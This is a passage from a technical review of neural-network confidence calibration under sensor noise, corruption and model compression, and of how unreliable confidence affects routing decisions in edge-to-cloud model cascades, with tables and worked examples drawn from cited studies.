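$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \, - \, (a_k - a_j)}}$$

Class $k$ leads because $v_k \cdot x$ is larger than $v_j \cdot x$ for every other class $j$, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows and the confidence approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a difference of 0.5 between $v_k \cdot x$ and $v_j \cdot x$, the confidence rises from 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.92 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 10$, although the input contains no more evidence for the class.

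The theorem holds for almost every input direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights $v$ in the region concerned. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network, doesn't help, because the differences between them still grow without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that adds an extra output class, which provably keeps the confidence in the original classes from growing in this way.

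A sensor can't return arbitrarily large values, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real readings. Hein and colleagues point this out for images, whose pixels have a fixed range, so they also ran experiments on a CIFAR-10 network. They scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. Those images are saturated random patterns, very unlike what a slightly noisy camera would produce.

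Without any scaling, a network for photographs gave smoothed random noise an average confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 for real test photographs. A network for handwritten digits separated noise from real input much better, averaging 0.463 on noise and 0.991 on digits. The same kind of training can therefore produce networks with very different confidence on meaningless input.

Hein and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a network to lower its confidence. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly over all classes on those images. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and its test error stayed at 8.87%. The effect on other unfamiliar images varied. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327, but on CIFAR-100,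 which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, it only fell from 0.764 to 0.761.

### Confidence can fall and still be too high

Many networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which at first seems to contradict the theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The easier it was to tell the test data from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a single cautious prediction. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples, which is 0.1 for each CIFAR-10 class.

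Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights amplify the directions in which the features of training examples usually lie. The features of an unfamiliar input match those directions less well, so they shrink from layer to layer. The constants added in each layer then make up most of the output, and in the networks they examined, those constants alone gave nearly the cautious answer. Both results can hold because the theorem describes inputs whose numbers grow without limit, while most corrupted photographs stay within the normal range and merely look unfamiliar.

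A model can become less confident under noise and still be poorly calibrated, because its accuracy may drop further. Suppose noise reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 50% and its average confidence from 0.92 to 0.75. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.02 to 0.25.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration under such shifts. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. They also tested models on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, text on unfamiliar topics, and records from a set of 37 million online advertising records with categories randomly replaced. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

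The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted test sets. The recalibration method mentioned above, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number, which the researchers chose using clean validation examples.

| Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unmodified | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
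| ImageNet, unmodified | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the unmodified network's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.288 or more. Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet of the same depth on CIFAR-10 and found that its outputs became less confident as the images shifted further from the training data. Together, the two studies suggest that such a network's confidence falls on corrupted images, but more slowly than its accuracy.

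Temperature scaling made the networks well calibrated on clean images and kept ECE low under mild corruption, but ECE then rose steeply with severity. On the advertising data, it raised the median ECE under shift from 0.097 to 0.113. In the digit experiment, accuracy on clean data was also a poor guide to performance under shift. The method that learns a probability distribution for each weight, instead of a single value, had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. On the larger tasks, averaging several separately trained networks worked best.

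### Newer networks start from a different place

Ovadia and colleagues tested networks typical of 2019. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that calibration still deteriorated with corruption, but much more slowly in some newer designs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six designs on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. The three older designs, including a ResNet, went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as corruption worsened. The three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE improved, falling as corruption worsened.

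Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in nearly all of these networks, but ECE can still improve because it uses the absolute value of the gap between the two. If a network's confidence starts 0.02 above its accuracy and corruption adds 0.06, its error grows to 0.08. If its confidence starts 0.09 below its accuracy, the same shift reduces the error to 0.03. ConvNeXt was underconfident on clean images, with an ECE of 0.094, so it had plenty of room to improve this way. Hekler and colleagues also found that the shift itself was smaller in the newest networks.

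The same pattern appeared on real photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a second ImageNet test set collected by following the original procedure, the newest networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. These results are weak evidence about models on microcontrollers, because much of the newest networks' performance comes from extensive training on very large image collections. An edge model trained from scratch on 50,000 photographs is more like the ResNets in the study by Ovadia and colleagues.

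### Are smaller models less overconfident?

Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested models of the right size in *QUTE*, which proposes a small ensemble for microcontrollers. They trained ResNets with one to four residual stacks (groups of convolutional layers) on CIFAR-10, then measured each network on clean and corrupted images.

| Residual stacks | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
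|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.034 | 20% | 0.280 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.032 | 21% | 0.252 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.037 | 27% | 0.253 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.056 | 25% | 0.426 |

The average confidence can't exceed the accuracy by more than the ECE, so on corrupted images it was at most 0.46 for the two-stack network and 0.68 for the four-stack one. The averages were close to these limits if the networks were overconfident at every level of confidence. The four-stack network was the most accurate on clean images, so an engineer who chose a model by its clean accuracy would have picked the one that was by far the most overconfident on corrupted images.

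Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that smaller models are less overconfident on corrupted inputs, but their table shows only that the largest of the four networks had a clearly higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the others. The smallest had a slightly higher ECE than the two-stack and three-stack networks. The comparison also covers only one dataset and one network design.

The low accuracy on corrupted images is a more serious problem. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a device with an accuracy of 20–27% needs a new camera or model more than it needs good calibration. The low accuracy is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When Ghanathe and Wilton added early exits to ResNet-8, which has three stacks, and averaged the exits' outputs, it reached F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.64 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and it is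 usually close to accuracy when classes are equally common. Averaging a few exits is unlikely to raise accuracy from 27% to about 60%, so the two tests may have used different images or training. Until someone repeats the size comparison, the exact ECE values are weak evidence.

Larger studies have found different effects of model size. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network, and under medium and strong corruption the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Contrary to Ghanathe and Wilton's trend, Minderer and colleagues found that larger models within most families kept their calibration better under corruption, especially after temperature scaling. Many of their models were pretrained on very large image datasets, some with 300 million images.

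Minderer and colleagues also warn that ECE can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Each bin has a limited number of predictions, so its measured accuracy is slightly off by chance, and taking absolute values turns these chance differences into extra error. This bias grows with the number of bins and is smaller for more accurate models. In one comparison, the number of bins alone determined whether more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated. The bias could easily reorder the first three networks in the table above, whose ECE values are close, but it is too small to explain the jump from 0.253 to 0.426.

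### Fog and noise affect confidence differently

Averages over many corruptions hide large differences between faults. Ghanathe and Wilton measured how far the average confidence of the same four networks fell from its value on clean images under artificial fog and under Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel.

| Residual stacks | Fall in confidence, fog | Fall in confidence, Gaussian noise |
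|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% |
| 2 | 24% | −1.2% (a rise) |
| 3 | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 13% |

The smallest network reacted strongly to fog and weakly to noise. The two-stack network's average confidence rose slightly under noise, so a routing rule based on low confidence would have had almost no indication of a problem. A noise robustness test would have ranked the networks differently from a fog test.

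Ghanathe and Wilton attribute the pattern to the type of uncertainty. They argue that fog mainly causes epistemic uncertainty, which shallow networks capture better, while Gaussian noise mainly causes aleatoric uncertainty, which deeper networks capture better. But noise involves both kinds, because it destroys information and is also unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean photographs. The results cover two faults and don't include the accuracy under each, so we can't tell whether a 30% fall in confidence is too much, too little or about right.

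Kang and colleagues offer another possible reason why faults differ. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. Blur made the network's internal features smaller and moved its output towards the cautious answer, as in most of their tests. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, made the features larger and moved the output further from the cautious answer. The network also estimated higher ages for noisier faces. They tentatively suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a fault that resembles evidence the network uses can make its answer more extreme instead of more cautious.

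The effect of degraded input on a small model's confidence depends on the model's training as well as the fault. On foggy images of handwritten digits, Ghanathe and Wilton compared their ensemble with a version that had the same structure but different training and temperature scaling. Median confidence was 0.51 for their ensemble and 0.99 for the other version. So fog lowers confidence in some small models but barely changes it in others.

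When Baek and colleagues varied the lighting and the settings of a real camera, EfficientNet-B0's largest softmax probability was spread across the whole range from values typical of familiar photographs to values typical of images of unrelated textures. Some badly captured photographs therefore received scores typical of good ones.

### Small models that are badly overconfident

Many edge models are badly calibrated even on clean data, which casts doubt on the idea that small networks are less overconfident and so have an advantage in routing. Ghanathe and Wilton report an ECE of 0.014 for a four-layer network that reads digits, 0.026 for one that recognises spoken words and 0.049 for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. Their MobileNetV2 had an ECE of 0.416 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The model's F1 score was 0.35, so its average confidence was probably around 0.77. The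 0.45 MB network that Al-Atat and colleagues used for routing was also overconfident.

Overconfidence also causes problems when a small model's probabilities are used to build a set of possible answers. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* that an overconfident edge model produces sets that are too small and miss the correct answer too often.

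These findings may be consistent if a model's size is judged relative to the difficulty of its task and the amount of training data, not by parameter count alone. Guo and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence applies once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. A one-stack ResNet that reaches only 72% on CIFAR-10 test images probably never gets to that point. MobileNetV2 is small enough for a phone, but it was trained for 200 epochs on TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class. It may have memorised most of them while learning little that carried over to new photographs. On this account, a tiny network on an easy task can also become overconfident, and a large one with plenty of varied data may not.

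The explanation is plausible but untested for models of this size. To check it, researchers could train several sizes of one design on the same data, each from several random starting points, and record accuracy on both the training and test images. They could then measure confidence minus accuracy for each fault and severity. If training accuracy predicted this gap better than the number of parameters did, the effect of size in the *QUTE* experiment would be a side effect of how closely the models fit their training data. Design would still matter, since Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between model families.

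Some models are so overconfident from the start that a shift barely changes their calibration. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested two models from a search-and-rescue robot on simulated images of a disaster arena and photographs of the real arena. One model, which classifies patches of terrain, was right on 60.4% of the simulated patches and 58.1% of the real ones, with ECEs of 0.385 and 0.403. The small rise in ECE was indistinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for the similarity between patches from the same image, but the ECE was clearly large in both settings.

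### How a nearly blind detector got a good score

Judged only by its accuracy and ECE, the second model in the same study appeared to work far better in the real arena than in the simulated one. This model, YOLOv8m-seg, labels pixels by the kind of object or surface they belong to. On simulated pictures, it labeled 54.0% of the scored pixels correctly, with an ECE of 0.448. On real photographs, its accuracy was 98.5% and its ECE was 0.035.

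The detector had almost stopped labelling anything. It labels a pixel only if its score there exceeds a threshold, and it labelled 6.0% of the pixels in the simulated pictures but only 1.0% in the photographs. The few it labelled in the photographs were easy ones with confidence close to 1, and nearly all the labels were right. The researchers calculated accuracy and ECE from labelled pixels alone, so the other 99% of pixels in the photographs didn't count towards either figure.

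The same thing can happen in a cascade if an engineer measures calibration only on the answers that the device accepts. Suppose a camera accepts 70% of its answers in clear weather but only 5% in fog, all for pictures of large objects close to the lens. The ECE of the accepted answers could be very low in fog, while the device sends nearly every picture to the server and drains its battery. Calculating ECE on every input before applying the threshold avoids the problem, but it requires the model's answers and the correct labels for the deferred inputs too. If those aren't available, the engineer has to report the share of accepted inputs next to the ECE, as Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend for the share of pixels that a detector labels.

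## Does shrinking a model to fit a device damage its confidence?

A trained network rarely goes onto a device unchanged. A network with 400,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 1.6 MB, but a typical microcontroller has only 1 MB of flash storage. Engineers shrink networks in three main ways. Quantization stores the numbers in fewer bits, pruning removes weights that contribute little, and distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model, usually a larger one. Quantization to 8 bits usually changes accuracy and confidence only slightly. With 4 bits or fewer, the damage can be severe, and noisy input makes it worse. Pruning did little harm in its main test, in which the researchers retrained each network after pruning it.

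### How rounding changes a close decision

Quantization replaces each number $f$ with a whole number $q$. Ferianc, Maji and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the usual formula for converting it back:

$$f \approx S(q - Z)$$

Here $S$ is the step between neighbouring values and $Z$ is the whole number that stands for zero. Eight bits allow 256 values of $q$, and four bits allow 16. An 8-bit network needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one and can run up to four times as fast. Engineers usually quantize both the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The activations depend on the input, so engineers run sample inputs through the network and set the step from the range of values they observe.

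Suppose the last layer of a network chooses between classes A and B using two features. The weights are 0.88 and 0.29 for A, and 0.31 and 0.71 for B. Rounding them to four bits with a step of 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.2 for A, and 0.4 and 0.8 for B.

| Features | Logits of A and B, full precision | Answer and confidence | Logits of A and B, 4 bits | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.17 and 1.02 | A, 0.54 | 1.0 and 1.2 | B, 0.55 |
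| 3 and 1 | 2.93 and 1.64 | A, 0.78 | 2.6 and 2.0 | A, 0.65 |

In the first row, rounding flips a close decision and barely changes the confidence. In the second row, the answer stays the same, but the confidence falls from 0.78 to 0.65. If an engineer had set a routing threshold of 0.7 using the full-precision network, the quantized network would defer this input.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for a flip. The runner-up overtakes the leader if rounding raises its logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits. In the first row, the relative change is 0.35 and the margin is 0.15, so the answer flips. In the second, the change is 0.69 and the margin is 1.29, so it does not. Eight bits over the same range would give a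 step of 0.0125, which could change the first margin by at most 0.025, so the answer would stay A.

### Corruption narrows the margin

The same rounding error does more damage when the input is poor, because the network's margin is already smaller. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, measured this in a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They compared 5,000 clean ImageNet pictures with versions altered by each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity.

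The full-precision network's margin fell from 3.78 on clean images to 2.05 on corrupted ones. A margin of 3.78 makes the leading class about 44 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 2.05 makes it about 8 times as probable. The rounding error in the activations changed by at most 3.2%. The last two columns of the table give the share of all images that the full-precision network classified correctly and the quantized one got wrong.

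| Precision | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Right, then wrong, clean | Right, then wrong, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.3% | 55.6% | – | – |
| 8 bits | 84.1% | 54.4% | 1.08% | 3.82% |
| 6 bits | 82.7% | 47.7% | 3.50% | 11.79% |
| 4 bits | 82.9% | 47.3% | 3.18% | 11.86% |
| 3 bits | 76.8% | 28.4% | 10.18% | 29.70% |

Corruption raised the share of lost answers by 2.7 points at 8 bits and by 19.5 points at 3 bits. The drop in accuracy understates how many answers change. At 8 bits on corrupted images, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, but 3.8% of the images went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right.

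The quantization method matters as well as the number of bits. The 6-bit and 4-bit rows look alike because Cha and colleagues used a different method for each. When they applied the 4-bit method at 6 bits, accuracy on corrupted images was 54.8% instead of 47.7%. Activations were also more sensitive to reduced precision than weights. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the network reached 54.1%, almost the same as with 8 bits for both, but reducing the activations to 4 bits as well lowered accuracy by another 6.8 points.

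One reason is that each activation's range stays fixed after the engineer sets it. Corruption shifts and squeezes the activations within that range, so values that used to be distinct can round to the same number. At 6 bits, a fifth of the channels in the layers examined lost at least half a bit of resolution. Cha and colleagues propose correcting the activations during use.

These experiments simulated low-precision arithmetic on a workstation and used a Jetson Orin Nano only to measure speed and memory. The vision transformer is far too large for a microcontroller. The argument about margins should carry over to smaller networks, but the percentages may not.

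### Why accuracy can survive while calibration does not

Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) had already used the idea that close decisions change first to explain why image networks often keep their accuracy after quantization. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, they kept the activations at 8 bits and lowered the weights from 8 bits to 4. Answers with low confidence changed first. Many of these were already wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. Confident answers, which are more often right, changed only at lower precision.

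This is fairly good news for a cascade on clean inputs, because a device with a high threshold would have deferred many of those fragile answers anyway. But Xia and colleagues also concluded that overconfidence may protect accuracy from rounding if it gives correct answers larger margins, so training a network to be better calibrated could make it more fragile. Their evidence is suggestive. A very overconfident ResNet-56 lost less accuracy for each confident answer that changed than a better-calibrated ResNet-50, but the two networks were trained on different datasets, and the rounding noise probably differed too.

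Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, measured calibration after quantization in three compact networks, ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne. They used CIFAR-100 and images of tissue from colorectal cancer slides. Calibration got worse as accuracy fell, and it worsened most with 4-bit activations. On CIFAR-100, MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three at full precision, but its quantized versions were very badly calibrated. GhostNet-VGG's calibration was the least affected by quantization. Temperature scaling corrected most of the quantized networks but not the 4-bit versions of MobileOne.

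Kuang and Wong point to a possible cause in the design of ShuffleNetV2 and MobileOne. Both use depthwise-separable convolutions, which accumulate larger rounding errors. Networks for small devices often use these convolutions because filtering each channel separately saves computation.

The 2021 and 2023 results conflict less than they seem to. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly in ResNets and always with 8-bit activations, while Kuang and Wong measured calibration in more fragile designs and went down to 4-bit activations. Xia and colleagues also found the compact MobileNetV2 more fragile than ResNet-50. MobileOne was well calibrated before quantization and badly damaged by it, as we would expect from Xia and colleagues' argument about overconfidence.

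### Pruning, and the effect of retraining

Pruning gave better results. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned VGG networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways, at ratios of up to 70%. Removing the individual weights closest to zero lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) at every ratio. Removing whole filters or channels left ECE similar or lower at ratios up to 40–50%, and slightly higher beyond that.

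On corrupted images, the pruned networks' ECE was also similar to or lower than the unpruned networks' at all five levels of severity. Corruption raised ECE by more than 400% at the highest severity, and pruning neither caused nor prevented this increase. Pruning also preserved accuracy on corrupted images, except in a ResNet-164 that had lost about 60% or more of its channels. Mitra and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy pruning did reduce accuracy on corrupted images, so its effect on accuracy isn't settled.

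The result is less useful for a small device for two reasons. Removing individual weights gave the best calibration, but it saves no time or memory without special software or chips, because ordinary hardware can't skip scattered zeros. In the filter-pruned ResNet, the pruning ratio covered only the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, so a ratio of 50% removed far less than half of the network.

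Retraining is the most likely reason that pruning left calibration intact while quantization damaged it. Mitra and colleagues trained each pruned network for another 40 epochs, which let the remaining weights compensate. Xia and colleagues, like Kuang and Wong, quantized trained networks without retraining them.

Ferianc and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They took Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and trained them for ten more epochs while simulating the rounding, a method called quantization-aware training. The uncertainty estimates kept their quality at 8 bits and somewhat below, although some versions collapsed at 3 or 4 bits. Retraining therefore seems to help, but it doesn't always work when the rounding is severe.

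Spare capacity may also matter. VGG-19 is very large for sorting small photographs into ten classes, so it can lose many weights it doesn't need. An eight-layer network that already fits on a microcontroller has far fewer weights it can do without. A fair test would quantize and prune the same small network separately, with and without retraining, and measure ECE on the same clean and corrupted images.

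### Language models: small average changes, large individual ones

Yang and colleagues quantized eight language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits and tested them on nine sets of questions. Confidence here is the probability a model gives to its chosen option. Across the 72 combinations of model and question set, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58–67% of cases, depending on the quantization method. But the average change was small, ranging from a fall of 0.009 to a rise of 0.015.

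Confidence changed more on individual questions than that average suggests. The gap between the probabilities of the top two options changed by 0.14 to 0.19 on average, enough to move many answers across a routing threshold. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the full-precision models' average confidence was 0.842 when right and 0.707 when wrong. After one common form of quantization, the averages were 0.806 and 0.682, so the difference shrank from 0.135 to 0.125.

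The result also depends on the sample text used during quantization. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds weights so that each layer's output on the sample stays close to the original. Engineers call this sample "calibration data", but the term is unrelated to confidence calibration. Yang and colleagues tested the models on SQuAD2, where they had to decide whether a passage answers a question. With Wikipedia text as the sample, the quantized models agreed with their full-precision versions on 74% of questions. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the sample was questions on which the full-precision model had low confidence.

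Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is small enough for a phone, accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Average agreement was 85% across all eight models and 94% without it. These averages imply that the quantized Llama-3.2-1B agreed with its full-precision version only about a quarter of the time, on a question with two possible answers. Size alone can't explain this, because one of the other seven models had half as many parameters.

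### Distillation can teach a model to sound certain

A language model can also write its confidence as a number after its answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how that number changes when a model is distilled from itself. The teacher is the same model given extra information, such as the correct solution. The student sees only the question but learns to match the teacher's output, including its near-total certainty.

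A student model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to match its teacher's confidence, reported a confidence of 1.0 while failing nearly half the time. Zhang and colleagues then had the student attempt each training question several times, usually eight, and trained it to match the share of attempts that succeeded instead. After this change, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reported an average confidence of about 0.3 at about 58% accuracy.

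The paper describes the corrected version's average confidence of 0.3 as an honest reflection of the model's limits, but it is underconfident by almost as much as many models are overconfident. With a threshold of 0.8, a device running the first version would accept every answer, including the wrong ones. At most 38% of the corrected version's answers could reach that threshold, so the device would defer at least 62% of them, and many of those would be right.

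Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was already overconfident before distillation. It stated an average confidence of 0.90 on science questions and answered 31% of them correctly. Afterwards it stated 0.97 and answered 49% correctly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. The gap also narrowed, sometimes only slightly, whenever Zhang and colleagues tested either of their two main models on the kind of task used to distill it. When they tested the models on a different kind of task, the gap widened slightly in three cases and from 0.49 to 0.57 in the fourth, which was the other main model, Olmo-3-7B, on science questions. Their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse therefore fits unfamiliar tasks better than familiar ones.

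The stronger evidence of harm is in how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. When Qwen3-8B had to choose the right software tool for a request, its confidence after distillation was close to 1 almost every time. A correct answer scored strictly higher than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6% before distillation. With so many ties, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

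In this study the teacher and student were the same model, and the confidence was a written number instead of a softmax probability. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities, which is how many edge models are made.

### When to measure confidence

An engineer should measure confidence on the compressed model in the form that ships, because earlier measurements apply to a different model. MobileOne's good calibration at full precision did not predict how well its quantized versions were calibrated, and a language model's behavior after quantization depended on the sample text used. The routing threshold needs checking again after any change to the number of bits, the quantization method or the sample inputs.

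The measurement should also use the software and chip that will run the model. Most of these studies simulated low precision on a larger computer, and Ferianc and colleagues note that rounding can depend on the hardware. The test inputs should include degraded readings from the real sensor. The 8-bit vision transformer lost 1.1% of all answers to rounding on clean images, which an engineer might reasonably ignore, but it lost 3.8% on badly corrupted images.

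Finding the right threshold takes labelled examples, which are often scarce for degraded inputs. Without labels, an engineer can still run the compressed and full-precision models on recordings from the device and count how often their answers differ. The engineer can first check the disagreements where the compressed model's confidence is above the threshold, because the device would act on those answers.

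## How does unreliable confidence break routing?

A routing rule can make two kinds of mistake. A bad acceptance keeps a wrong answer that the larger model would have corrected. A needless deferral sends the larger model an input that it will answer no better than the edge model would. Bad acceptances lower accuracy, and the device cannot detect them without the correct labels. Needless deferrals use extra time, energy and bandwidth, so an engineer can see their effect on network traffic and battery life.

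*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the edge model needs 20% as much computation as the larger model. If the cascade defers every input, it uses 120% as much computation as the larger model would alone, because both models process every input. The worst possible rule defers only the inputs that the edge model had already got right, which adds computation without improving accuracy.

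In this example, the cascade uses fewer resources than the larger model alone only while it defers less than 80% of inputs. Based on Behera and colleagues' measurements on the Raspberry Pi, their cascade would stop saving time at a deferral rate of 83% and stop saving energy at 78%. Sensor noise can therefore eliminate the edge model's savings well before the device defers every input.

### When the larger model also makes mistakes

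The basic routing rule defers when $q$, the probability that the edge model is correct, is below $1 - b$, where $b$ is the cost of deferral. It relies on the assumption, which Moothedath and colleagues defend, that the larger model is always right. Now let $a$ be the probability that the larger model is right about the present input. Accepting the edge model's answer still costs $1 - q$ on average, but deferring costs $b$ plus the larger model's own chance of error, $1 - a$. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

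$$1 - q > b + (1 - a), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < a - b.$$

A device should defer to a larger model when $q$, the probability that its own answer is right, is below the larger model's probability of being right minus the cost of deferring. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule does better for two fixed models. With a deferral cost of 0.1 and a larger model that is right 94% of the time, the device should defer whenever $q$ is below 0.84. If noise cuts the larger model's accuracy to 60%, the threshold should fall to 0.50.

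Suppose the edge model has a probability $q = 0.70$ of being right. Accepting its answer has an expected loss of 0.30. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.16 when the larger model is 94% accurate and 0.50 when it is 60% accurate. After such a drop in accuracy, a device that kept the old threshold of 0.84 would still defer, adding 0.20 to the expected loss on each such input. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, in general, the expected loss added by a wrong routing decision is the distance between $q$ and the right threshold.

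Sensor noise can break routing even if the edge model's confidence stays perfectly calibrated. The confidence would fall by the right amount and the device would defer more, but the larger model would receive the same bad readings. An engineer who set the threshold on clean data would have to lower it, and would need to know how much the noise had hurt the larger model.

The larger model's accuracy also varies from one input to the next. Suppose the edge model gives two photographs a calibrated confidence of 0.5. One shows an unusual object that the larger model recognises 95% of the time, and the other is so underexposed that the larger model is also right only half the time. Deferral helps only with the unusual object, but a threshold on the edge model's confidence treats both photographs the same. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, thresholding a calibrated confidence score loses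 nothing if ranking inputs by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by $q - a$. The two orders match when the larger model is equally reliable on every input.

One study demonstrated the problem with a larger model that specialized in dogs. The edge model, a MobileNetV2, had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The larger model had trained on every dog picture, covering 119 classes, but on only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Deferring by the edge model's confidence alone sent the larger model many non-dog pictures, which it classified badly. A rule that also used the larger model's confidence deferred mainly dogs and was much more accurate, but it could only serve as a comparison because it has to run the larger model on every input.

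A device could instead learn to predict from the edge model's outputs when the larger model will do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such predictors helped in several settings but could overfit their training examples. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found further problems when it tested learned deferral rules on images with added noise and blur. When the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring, one rule sometimes deferred fewer images instead of more. Another avoided this problem but performed badly on noisy images. Deferring based on the classifier's own uncertainty worked better than the learned rules under both noise and blur.

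### A cascade tested on noise, blur and weather

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tracked routing decisions as image quality fell. They trained a small convolutional network and a larger ResNet-18 on clean images, separately for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then tuned the small network with the method of Rabanser and colleagues, which rewards high confidence on correct answers and pushes the class probabilities towards equal values on wrong ones. The cascade accepted the small network's answer if its largest softmax probability was at least 0.7, a threshold that stayed fixed throughout.

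They judged the routing by a deferral score, also from Rabanser and colleagues. It compares the cascade's accuracy with that of two reference strategies, random deferral and ideal deferral, which sends the small model's errors first:

$$s_d = \frac{A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is a strategy's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates from 0 to 1.

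Suppose the small model is 75% accurate and the larger one 94%. Deferring a random quarter of the images gives an accuracy of about 80%. Deferring exactly the quarter that the small model got wrong gives 94%, if the larger model is also right wherever the small one is. A cascade that reaches 89% at this deferral rate achieves about 65% of the possible gain over random deferral. The score is based on this comparison over all deferral rates, with 0 meaning no better than random deferral and 1 meaning ideal deferral.

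The deferral score measures ranking quality and doesn't depend on the threshold, so a cascade can have a high score and still work badly. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the version with the best score, 0.861, was 58.4% accurate, while the untuned small network reached 75.2% on its own. Mitra and colleagues chose a version that scored 0.686 and was 92.2% accurate, close to ResNet-18's 94.1%.

| Test images | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
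|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Weather effects, mildest to most severe | about 90% to 75% | about 68% to 42% |
| Noise, mildest to most severe | about 58% to 38% | about 46% to 10% |
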